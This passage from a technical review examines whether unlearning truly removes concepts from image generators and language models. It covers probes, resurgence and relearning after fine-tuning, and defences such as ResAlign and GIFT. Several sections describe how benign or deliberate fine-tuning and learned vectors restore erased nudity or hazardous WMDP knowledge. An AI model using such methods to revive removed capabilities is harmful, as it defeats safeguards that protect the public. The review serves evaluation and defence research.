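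A probe that only reads internal activity can also mislead. Researchers have to train it on examples of the target, so it may find signs of the target even in a model that never learned it. A retrained model is therefore a useful comparison here too. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class, which avoids the problem of pretraining. They compared other classifiers' internal activity with that of these ten on pictures of the missing class, rating similarity from 0 to 1. Another retrained classifier scored 0.80 on average. Seven unlearned classifiers scored between 0.02 and 0.63, although six of them almost never recognised the class. But a low score does not prove that a classifier kept the class, since the lowest came from a method that had badly damaged the whole model.

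The objection applies more to some of Lu and colleagues' probes than to others. Started pictures come from the original model, and learned vectors are fitted to example pictures of the target. Extra noise supplies no description of the target. CLIP helps to choose among the finished pictures, but the unlearned model draws them. The extra-noise figures of 21.9 per cent for UCE and 30.7 per cent for ESD-x are therefore better evidence that those models kept the concept than the higher figures for learned vectors.

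The safety risk from each route also depends on what a person needs to use it. Started pictures and SAE-Audit require the original model, which can already produce the concept, so they are more useful for understanding unlearning than for estimating the risk of misuse. Learning a vector requires only the unlearned model and some example pictures. If the vector reliably restores the concept, the unlearned model is unsafe to release, even if some of the knowledge came from the vector.

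### Probes of unlearned language models

Researchers have found similar signs of retained knowledge in language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) first explains how a model could still contain an answer that it no longer gives. The last layer gives every possible next word a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only options are "florist", with a score of 2, and "baker", with a score of 1. Their probabilities are about 73 and 27 per cent, and adding 5 to both scores doesn't change them. If the internal state stores the answer along a direction that raises all scores equally, the information is present but has no effect on the output.

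They express this with two limits:

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\leq\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;R)\geq\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $S$ is the sensitive answer, $Z$ the next word, $C$ the text so far and $R$ the internal state. $\mu_S$ is the average position of the state along the chosen direction for each answer, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around them. $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the direction affects the word scores. Training can reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero without changing the second limit, and the output then reveals nothing through this direction. This proves that hidden retention is possible but doesn't show that any particular method causes it.

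To look for knowledge that remains after unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on each layer of several unlearned models to turn the internal state back into text. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders usually recovered more than the models' answers revealed. For example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for a party described in a news article, but decoders on an earlier layer gave the right one.

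These decoders add nothing to the model's activity, so the objection to SAE-Audit does not apply to them in the same form. But a related one does, because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained them on 80 per cent of the material to be forgotten and tested them on the other 20 per cent. In TOFU, that material has 20 questions for each fictional author. Unless the split keeps all the questions about an author together, a decoder is trained and tested on facts about the same people, and may learn enough from the first set to guess the second. The researchers report no comparison with a model that never saw the material.

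One of at least two ways to deal with this is to train and test the probe on separate facts. *Inside-Out* (2025), which studies hidden knowledge in ordinary language models, trained its probe to judge whether answers were correct, using 2,000 questions filtered to share no facts with the test. Such a probe can learn what a correct answer looks like inside the model, but not the answers to the test questions.

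The other is to test a retrained model, as Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) did in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They trained probes to tell whether a text belonged to the material to be forgotten, and estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared. On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the material had 0.002 bits.

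With this control, the probes' training alone is unlikely to explain the result, so the result is better evidence of retention than the image generator probes provide. Goel and colleagues also found that models with more shared information were easier to restore, both by fine-tuning and by changing their internal activity, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. But their probes only detect whether a text was in the forgotten material, so they don't show that facts from it can be recovered. Their estimates are also lower limits, so information may remain even when the estimate is small.

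Which method looks best can depend on the questions used. In tests by Goel and colleagues, RMU left the least information in the model. But on WMDP's biosecurity questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered substantially more information from models unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned with NPO, even though RMU had the better multiple-choice score.

Comparing a model's internal activity before and after unlearning does not require training a probe. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that activity hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. This suggests that unlearning mainly affects how the model turns its internal state into an answer. It does not show that the earlier layers hold the forgotten facts, since those layers also do general work such as processing grammar.

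Results from TOFU may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training, because researchers add TOFU's facts by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested whether a probe for text that a small language model had memorised in its original training could also detect a secret added by fine-tuning. It could not, scoring 0.500 at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. The model had only 70 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Most dangerous knowledge in a language model comes from its original training, as nudity does in Stable Diffusion, so probes need testing on that kind of knowledge too.

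## Evidence from later fine-tuning

An unlearned concept can return by accident, even when no researcher is probing for it. People often fine-tune open-weight image generators for their own purposes. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data and is not intended to restore the target concept. If the concept returns anyway, researchers call it resurgence.

### Seven methods before and after fine-tuning

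In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) unlearned concepts with seven methods, fine-tuned each model on harmless pictures, and compared how often the target appeared before and after fine-tuning. Besides ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn, they tested SDD and EraseDiff, which train the model to treat the target's name much like an empty prompt. The seventh method, SHS, first selects the weights that matter most for the target, as SalUn does.

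The researchers set four unlearning tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.4: 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and four of I2P's unsafe categories (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). The fine-tuning pictures came from the same domain as the target but did not show it. The celebrity task used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. For unsafe content, the researchers used I2P prompts whose sample images had never been flagged by Q16, a classifier for inappropriate pictures.

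The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a classifier found the target, first after unlearning and then after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
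| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Pictures of ten other celebrities were enough to reverse ESD almost completely. MACE lost part of its effect on celebrities and none on objects, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe modest resurgence in all four tasks. The Iron Man results are less certain than the others because they rest on one character and five prompts. (SDD has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to draw anything.)

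Fine-tuning barely changed the UCE model's results in any task, but on unsafe content UCE had removed little that fine-tuning could restore. The test used only prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least 70 per cent of earlier sample images, and Q16 still flagged 64.9 per cent of the UCE model's images before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate for four of the other models was between 84 and 88 per cent, which is probably close to the original model's rate. MACE had the best result on unsafe content, since its rate started low and rose only slightly.

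The researchers also tested three of the methods on three of the tasks using Stable Diffusion 2.1. After fine-tuning, ESD's score rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent on celebrities and from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent on unsafe content. The rise on unsafe content is more worrying than the one on version 1.4, because ESD had suppressed far more of that content before fine-tuning. UCE was again stable on celebrities and ineffective on unsafe content, where its score went from 65.2 to 71.5 per cent.

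Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE holds up because it maps the target's name directly to a broader concept, while MACE depends partly on fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning can reverse. They tested UCE harder than the other methods, fine-tuning all the weights after LoRA produced no resurgence. Damage to the model may also have helped UCE on celebrities, since image quality collapsed when MACE's developers used UCE to unlearn 100 artists. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings in which the models remained useful.

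Resurgence required little training. When a MACE model was fine-tuned on a fifth as many celebrity pictures, a recogniser still identified the unlearned celebrities in 16 per cent of its images. With ESD, resurgence became more severe as more concepts were unlearned, but the other six methods showed no such trend.

They also found that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew an unlearned object when the prompt asked for a retained one, for example a car instead of an aeroplane. This was rare, happening on at most 0.77 per cent of prompts and never with three of the methods. Some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes that any further training could have introduced.

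### The linear model

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a denoiser simple enough to analyse mathematically, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in a noisy image $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. The target concept occupies a set of directions $C$, and unlearning has succeeded when $W$ has no component left in those directions. This condition is written $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ keeps only the part of a matrix that lies in $C$.

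Fine-tuning then changes $W$, and the argument is that the concept returns to the extent that these changes overlap the erased directions. Suppose the erased direction is $(1,0)$. An update of length 1 along $(0,1)$ has no component in that direction, but one along $(0.6,0.8)$ has a component of 0.6, even though the fine-tuning pictures may seem to have little to do with the concept.

The size of the change also depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Where it bends gently, the lowest point is further away, so the same gradient leads to a larger change. For a training step that lowers the loss as much as possible, the paper's appendix derives

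$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert\geq\frac{\lVert P_C\nabla L\rVert}{2\left(\bar{\alpha}_t\lambda+1-\bar{\alpha}_t\right)}$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the erased directions. If the gradient's erased component is 0.6 and $\bar{\alpha}_t=0.9$, the change is at least 0.3 when $\lambda=1$ and about 1.6 when $\lambda=0.1$. A weak overlap can therefore have a large effect in directions along which the new pictures hardly vary.

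Suriyakumar and colleagues go further and conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the overlap is not zero. They base this on a lower limit for the gradient:

$$\lVert P_C\nabla L\rVert\geq2\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S)$$

Here $S$ is the span of the fine-tuning gradients, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Even within $S$, $\gamma$ measures the smallest overlap between any one direction and the erased directions. If any direction in $S$ is at right angles to the erased directions, $\gamma$ is zero, and the formula gives only a lower bound of zero on the gradient.

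In the two-dimensional example, the update $(0.6,0.8)$ alone gives $\gamma=0.36$. A second update, $(0.8,0.6)$, overlaps the erased direction even more, but the two updates together span the whole plane, including $(0,1)$, so $\gamma$ falls to zero. The same happens whenever fine-tuning spans more directions than the concept does, as it usually would with a varied set of pictures. The limit therefore does not prove that any overlap brings the concept back.

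In this model, one can also calculate the gradient exactly. When $P_CW=0$, it is

$$P_C\nabla L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,P_C$$

This is never zero while there is noise, so the weights in the erased directions always start to move. This initial movement does not depend on the fine-tuning pictures. It comes from the training noise, which points in every direction and which $W$ has to predict. It also does not mean that the concept is returning. If the new pictures contain nothing along an erased direction, the best $W$ treats everything there as noise and removes it.

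The linear model illustrates how unrelated training could restore a concept, but it does not prove that this must happen, and Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to real networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) provides better evidence for the role of overlap by studying networks that learn logical clauses. Fine-tuning these networks on unrelated clauses consistently moved the weights along the line of the earlier erasure, which random drift would not explain well.

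### Golf balls, dogs and nudity

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found resurgence with a different design. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten related concepts, one after another. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. A newer image generator made the training pictures, and a classifier screened out any that showed the target. For four of the methods, the table gives the percentage of test pictures that showed the target before and after all ten rounds. Receler, the only method new to this report, adds small trained modules to the model.

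| Target | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 15 | 1 → 11 | 0 → 4 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 22 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | – | 31 → 53 | 0 → 13 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 33 | 4 → 24 | – |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | 16 → 70 | – | 0 → 61 |

As in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, ESD was much less stable than UCE, although Brad Pitt still became recognisable in 24 per cent of UCE's pictures. A method's stability on objects did not reliably predict its stability on nudity. With Receler, golf balls returned in only 4 per cent of pictures, but nudity returned in 61 per cent. MACE's increase in nudity is harder to interpret, because its pictures still matched their prompts poorly, with a CLIP score of 0.23 compared with 0.32 for the original model.

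Both studies are strong evidence about fine-tuning on related subjects but weaker evidence about fine-tuning on arbitrary ones. George and colleagues write that concepts revive even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts, but golf clubs are related to golf balls. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* also contradicts itself on the order of the ten concepts, which it describes once as starting with the most similar and once with the least. The scores after four and seven rounds therefore don't show whether distant concepts alone would have been enough to cause the revival. In the celebrity task, the other celebrities are also related to the target.

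In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) deliberately tried to restore ten unlearned object classes, using two fine-tuning procedures. With ESD, recognition of the unlearned objects rose from 0.5 per cent to 76.7 per cent with the first procedure and 47.0 per cent with the second, compared with 74.9 per cent for the original model. With UCE, it rose from 11.2 per cent to 48.8 and 58.3 per cent, respectively. UCE was stable under benign fine-tuning, but not under training aimed at the target.

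Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had remained in the models. But one of their two procedures trained the models on pictures of the target, which could have taught them the concept again. For artists' styles, it raised the average similarity score for ESD models to 0.666, about three times the original model's 0.219. A model that only regained what it had lost should not score so far above the original, so either the training added something or the score is unreliable. The other procedure used a model's own noise predictions, but it is unclear from the paper whether these came from the unlearned model or the original.

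### Relearning in language models

Researchers observed the same problem in language models, where they usually call it relearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on general background text about related subjects. They made sure that the text contained no direct answer to any test question. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10:

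| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent with a retention loss | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92, so these versions regained most of its ability to answer. They had unlearned through LoRA, which Hu and colleagues found made models especially easy to restore.

Models recovered more when the fine-tuning text was closely related to the forgotten material. On multiple-choice questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 24.7 per cent, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on gibberish left the score at 25.1 per cent, while relevant background text raised it to 43.8 per cent in German and 47.8 per cent in English. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, also reports more relearning when the new data overlap more with the unlearned data.

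A small experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how this might work. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together up to seven times, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". After the longest fine-tuning, the model produced "Mark" again in every test if the pair had appeared seven times, in 23 per cent of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Restoring one half of a strong association can evidently restore the other half, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it.

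The syntax of the fine-tuning text may matter as well as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that syntax is an overlooked cause of relearning, so sentences structured like the forgotten ones could restore knowledge even if they are about something else. This may help explain why very general text sometimes restores knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on ordinary web pages brought biology scores back to about the original level, usually early in training.

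Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts were still in the model. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing one of these facts gives little information about the others, so improvement on the held-back facts should come from information still in the model's weights.

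The measure of recovery was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88 per cent for all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent plus a retention loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a model that knew nothing would have a ratio of 31 per cent.

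The results differed for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's ratio was still high, but those of the other two methods were below 35 per cent. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

Fine-tuning can also reveal knowledge that prompt-based tests miss. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a language model scored zero on material it had been trained to forget using gradient ascent. Altered prompts, jailbreaks and examples in the prompt did not recover the material, but further training raised the score to 78.2, compared with 78.9 before unlearning.

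In both image generators and language models, fine-tuning on data that leave out the target can largely undo unlearning methods that work by further training. Image classifiers behave similarly. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers forget particular training pictures and then fine-tuned them only on the retained ones. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers the explanation that many methods mainly disturb the match between a classifier's internal features and its last layer. Further training could restore that match quickly.

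The language-model studies are less useful for judging UCE's stability, because none of them tested a comparable closed-form edit. They also suggest that relying on one measure can be misleading. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an RMU model's multiple-choice score rose after fine-tuning from 30.9 to 48.1 per cent, close to the original 51.8, but its written answers barely improved, from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10.

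### Recovery or fresh learning

Fine-tuning teaches models new things, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the knowledge was already there. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* using Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU's fictional authors existed. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy improved significantly, although it had no knowledge of those authors to recover. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

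Hu and colleagues ran a similar check and got the opposite result. They took models that had never learned the target material and fine-tuned them on the same text they had used for relearning. On TOFU, these models produced none of the missing book titles before or after fine-tuning. The results probably differ because of the form of the test. A model can use general patterns to choose among four options, but not to produce the title of an invented book. Hu and colleagues also ran this check for Harry Potter and the lists of names, but not for WMDP, where the base model already has the knowledge from its original training.

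As with probes, an otherwise similar model that never learned the target would separate the two explanations. Researchers would give it the same fine-tuning and subtract its improvement:

$$\text{recovery}=(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

where $U$ is the unlearned model's score and $N$ is the score of the model that never learned the target. If the unlearned model rises from 10 to 60 per cent and the other from 5 to 35, then 30 of the 50 points could be fresh learning, and only 20 are evidence of recovery.

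Deeb and Roger came close to this with their invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, not far above guessing. They also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to remain in the model, by teaching the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, freezing those layers, and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the target birthdays was 35 per cent after unlearning and 83 per cent after retraining on other birthdays. These two checks make their positive results more convincing than those of most relearning studies.

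Neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor Liu and Zhang report such a control for image generators, and the supplementary results from George and colleagues don't include one. This matters more in some experiments than in others. Ten celebrities' faces contain almost no information about what 100 other people look like, so fresh learning can't plausibly explain the rise in ESD's score from 14.4 to 95.0 per cent. That rise is strong evidence that the model had kept the faces.

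The nudity results are more ambiguous. Pictures related to nudity could show a lot of bare skin even after a classifier has removed the explicit ones, and a model that can already draw people might learn the rest from them. Without the control, nobody can say how much of MACE's rise from 16 to 70 per cent was recovery rather than new learning. The model produces nudity again in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better unlearning might help if the concept was still in the weights, but even complete removal would not last if the model can relearn the concept from harmless pictures.

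A concept that does not return after fine-tuning may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts that a method has hidden separately from one another. This may be what happens with UCE, which redirects each celebrity's name individually, so training on pictures of other people would do little to undo the change. UCE was the most stable method in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, yet Lu and colleagues readily recovered concepts from UCE models using learned vectors.

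## Unlearning designed to survive fine-tuning

Most unlearning losses depend only on a model's weights at the end of unlearning, so they do not penalise a model that will draw the target concept again after a little harmless training. In *SPQR*, a benchmark for benign fine-tuning, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) got explicit pictures from models unlearned with ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE, even though the fine-tuning data was harmless and unrelated to the unlearned concepts. Several newer methods therefore account for later fine-tuning during unlearning.

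### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, introduced ResAlign, which repeatedly simulates fine-tuning during unlearning and penalises any harm that returns. Its loss is

$$L=L_h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[L_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_h(\theta)\right]$$

$L_h$ is the negative of the denoising loss on unsafe pictures, so reducing it is gradient ascent on that loss. $R$ is a retention term, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after simulated fine-tuning. Once the terms are collected, the objective weights the current model's harm by $1-\beta$ and the harm after fine-tuning by $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the current model's harm drops out of the loss, and ResAlign worked badly.

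The difficulty is calculating how a change in the starting weights $\theta$ affects harm after fine-tuning. Tracing the effect back through every fine-tuning step takes so much memory that one A100 GPU could handle only three steps. Li and colleagues therefore assume that fine-tuning ends at a compromise between fitting the new data and staying near the starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

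Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\gamma$ controls how far the weights can move. The minimum of this expression is called the Moreau envelope of the loss. The approximation is reasonable for image generators because people usually fine-tune them briefly, with small changes to the weights.

At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\theta$ gives a linear system for the gradient $x$ that ResAlign needs:

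$$\left(H+\frac{1}{\gamma}I\right)x=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and $g$ is the gradient of the harm loss, both at the fine-tuned weights. The earlier steps of fine-tuning no longer appear. With $\gamma=1$, ResAlign solves the system by starting from $x_0=0$ and repeating

$$x_{k+1}=g-Hx_k$$

five times. This requires only the product of $H$ with a vector, which standard software can calculate without storing the enormous matrix.

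For a model with a single weight, $H=0.5$ and $g=1$, the five iterations give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, close to the exact answer of 0.667. Several earlier defences use the shortcut of stopping after the first iteration, which gives 1 here. This shortcut assumes that moving the starting point moves the end point by the same amount, but fine-tuning partly cancels the move when its loss curves upwards. With $H=2$, the iterations give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, moving further from the correct answer of 0.333 at each step. Li and colleagues report that the iteration converged quickly in practice, but that larger values of $\gamma$ made training less stable.

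ResAlign samples several fine-tuning setups at each unlearning step, because real users will not fine-tune exactly as a developer simulated. The setups vary in data, learning rate, number of steps, optimiser and loss, and use either LoRA or full fine-tuning. ResAlign averages the resulting gradients and updates the weights. Training takes about an hour on one GPU, compared with 14 minutes for ESD and three and a half hours for AdvUnlearn.

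### Results after benign fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested the models on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, before and after 200 steps of full fine-tuning. One set of fine-tuning pictures came from DreamBench++, a collection for teaching models new subjects and styles. The other came from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures people generated with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that NudeNet flagged and the FID before fine-tuning.

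| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | – | – | 16.90 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, worked very well before fine-tuning but lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. ResAlign had the lowest rate of nudity throughout, but about one picture in 15 still showed nudity after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. The data may be partly responsible, since Li and colleagues mention a publisher's guarantee of harmless content only for DreamBench++. ResAlign's pictures matched ordinary captions almost as well as the original model's, with a CLIP score of 31.0 against 31.2.

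RECE did surprisingly well for a method with no defence against fine-tuning. It matched or slightly beat IMMA, a defence that also trains against simulated fine-tuning. IMMA's rates after fine-tuning were 7.5 and 13.2 per cent. RECE builds on UCE, so its result agrees with the earlier finding that UCE's edits are unusually stable under benign fine-tuning.

The researchers also used four popular techniques to teach the ResAlign model a particular dog, Pokémon characters, styles of painting and individual faces. The rate stayed at or below 0.5 per cent, and the model learned the new subjects about as well as the original did. These were probably easier tests than DiffusionDB, because most of the pictures had little to do with nudity.

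In an ablation on DreamBench++, the rate after fine-tuning was 22.7 per cent without any of ResAlign's additions. Adding the gradient calculation with one fixed set-up lowered it only to 18.3 per cent. Also varying the simulated data lowered it to 3.2 per cent, and then varying the other settings lowered it to 1.9 per cent. The gradient calculation matters more than that first drop suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the one-step shortcut, the rate on DiffusionDB was about 16 per cent instead of 7.

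Variety in the simulation also affected which kinds of fine-tuning the model resisted. Under LoRA, the rate rose to 8.4 per cent for a version trained only against full fine-tuning, compared with 5.1 per cent for a version trained against both. This weakness seems to be common. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four related defences, including IMMA but not ResAlign, and found that their protection often failed when later training differed from what the developer had simulated.

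ResAlign can use other unlearning losses, but the benefit is then less clear. With ESD's loss, the rate rose from 6.1 per cent to 8.2 and 11.8 after LoRA fine-tuning. Plain ESD did much worse, but it was tested with full fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues found that full fine-tuning erodes the safety of most robust methods more than LoRA does, so some of the apparent gain may come from an easier test.

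The default version uses gradient ascent, so unsafe prompts often produce mosaics, grid patterns or distorted bodies, as do some harmless prompts with a similar meaning. FID on everyday captions can miss this damage. As with models that can no longer draw people, a low NudeNet rate doesn't show that the model can still draw the harmless content of unsafe prompts.

### Deliberate retraining on unsafe pictures

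ResAlign offers much less protection when the fine-tuning data are unsafe. Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the two harmless datasets in increasing proportions. Most other methods came close to the original model's rate once a fifth of the pictures were explicit. ResAlign's rate also rose but stayed well below theirs. In one test with only explicit pictures, it reached about 24 per cent, two-thirds of the original model's rate.

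The researchers concede that perfect resistance to such training may be impossible, because someone can teach the model the unwanted concept as if it were new. Image generators are good at learning new concepts from a few examples, and a defence that prevented this would also make them less useful. At best, ResAlign can make such retraining slower or less effective.

### The flatness explanation

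Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign moves the model to a flat region of the harm loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference. They treat the change caused by fine-tuning as a small random step $\xi$ of typical size $\sigma$, with an average of zero and no preferred direction. Expanding the harm loss to second order then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_h(\theta+\xi)-L_h(\theta)\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2L_h(\theta)\right)$$

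where $d$ is the number of weights. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The first-order term disappears because steps in opposite directions cancel out, so ResAlign's penalty on regained harm becomes a penalty on curvature.

The assumption that fine-tuning takes random steps is weak, because fine-tuning follows the gradient of its data. In the linear model of resurgence, the danger came from overlap between those gradients and the erased directions. Li and colleagues respond that a random step is a reasonable abstraction because ResAlign samples many datasets and set-ups. But each user fine-tunes on one dataset, and a low average over many simulated users does not protect against one whose data pushes the weights in a bad direction. The ablation also fits the explanation poorly. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, the choice of simulated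 data should hardly matter, yet varying the data brought the largest improvement.

A small trace does not guarantee flatness either. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and −4 in another, the trace is zero, but a step of 0.1 in the first direction from a point with no slope still raises the loss by 0.02. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their analysis qualitative. Their harm loss, like other gradient-ascent losses, also has no lowest point, so training could make the trace strongly negative instead of bringing all the curvatures close to zero.

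A simpler explanation is that ResAlign resists weight changes in the directions simulated during training, and that simulating more varied fine-tuning covers more of the directions produced by real users' fine-tuning. This would explain both the ablation result and the weaker protection against types of fine-tuning left out of the simulation.

### Separating safe and unsafe pictures

An earlier defence, from 2024, is meant to make unsafe pictures harder to relearn by changing how the model represents them. In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, Pan, Gao and colleagues used contrastive learning to push clean and harmful pictures further apart in the model's latent space. The idea comes from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn something very different.

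Pan and colleagues report that their method preserved clean images and effectively prevented harmful ones after malicious fine-tuning. Li and colleagues got much worse results in their benign tests. When they applied two versions of the method to an ESD model and fine-tuned it on DiffusionDB, the rates of harmful outputs were 24.7 and 28.3 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ESD alone. The FID also rose, to 47.2 and 31.7. The two papers tested different kinds of fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues were comparing a competitor with their own method. Even so, a defence against malicious fine-tuning should ideally not increase the risk of harmful outputs after benign fine-tuning.

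### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, also changed the model's internal activity, but without simulating an attack. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training step. One applies the normal denoising loss to safe pictures. The other changes the cross-attention layers to reduce

$$-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\beta\sum_j\lVert h_j-n_j\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy unsafe picture, $c$ is its prompt, $h_j$ is the activity of layer $j$ and $n_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as that activity. The first term is gradient ascent. The second is meant to remove information that could survive inside the model even when the output no longer shows it.

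GIFT draws new noise at each step, so its second term behaves differently from RMU's fixed random vector. No single output can match noise that keeps changing, so the output that minimizes squared error is the noise's average. The loss should therefore tend to flatten differences in the model's activity more than it makes that activity random.

In tests on Van Gogh's style, an ESD model relearned the style within 100 steps, while the GIFT model produced none of it for about 600. After that, the GIFT model copied the training pictures but still could not paint a cat in that style when asked. IMMA blocked the style for longer but damaged the model's ability to draw and learn safe subjects. For explicit content, the evidence is mostly sample pictures, so it is hard to tell how often GIFT would fail. Abdalla and colleagues protected against only one concept at a time.

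### DiMUM

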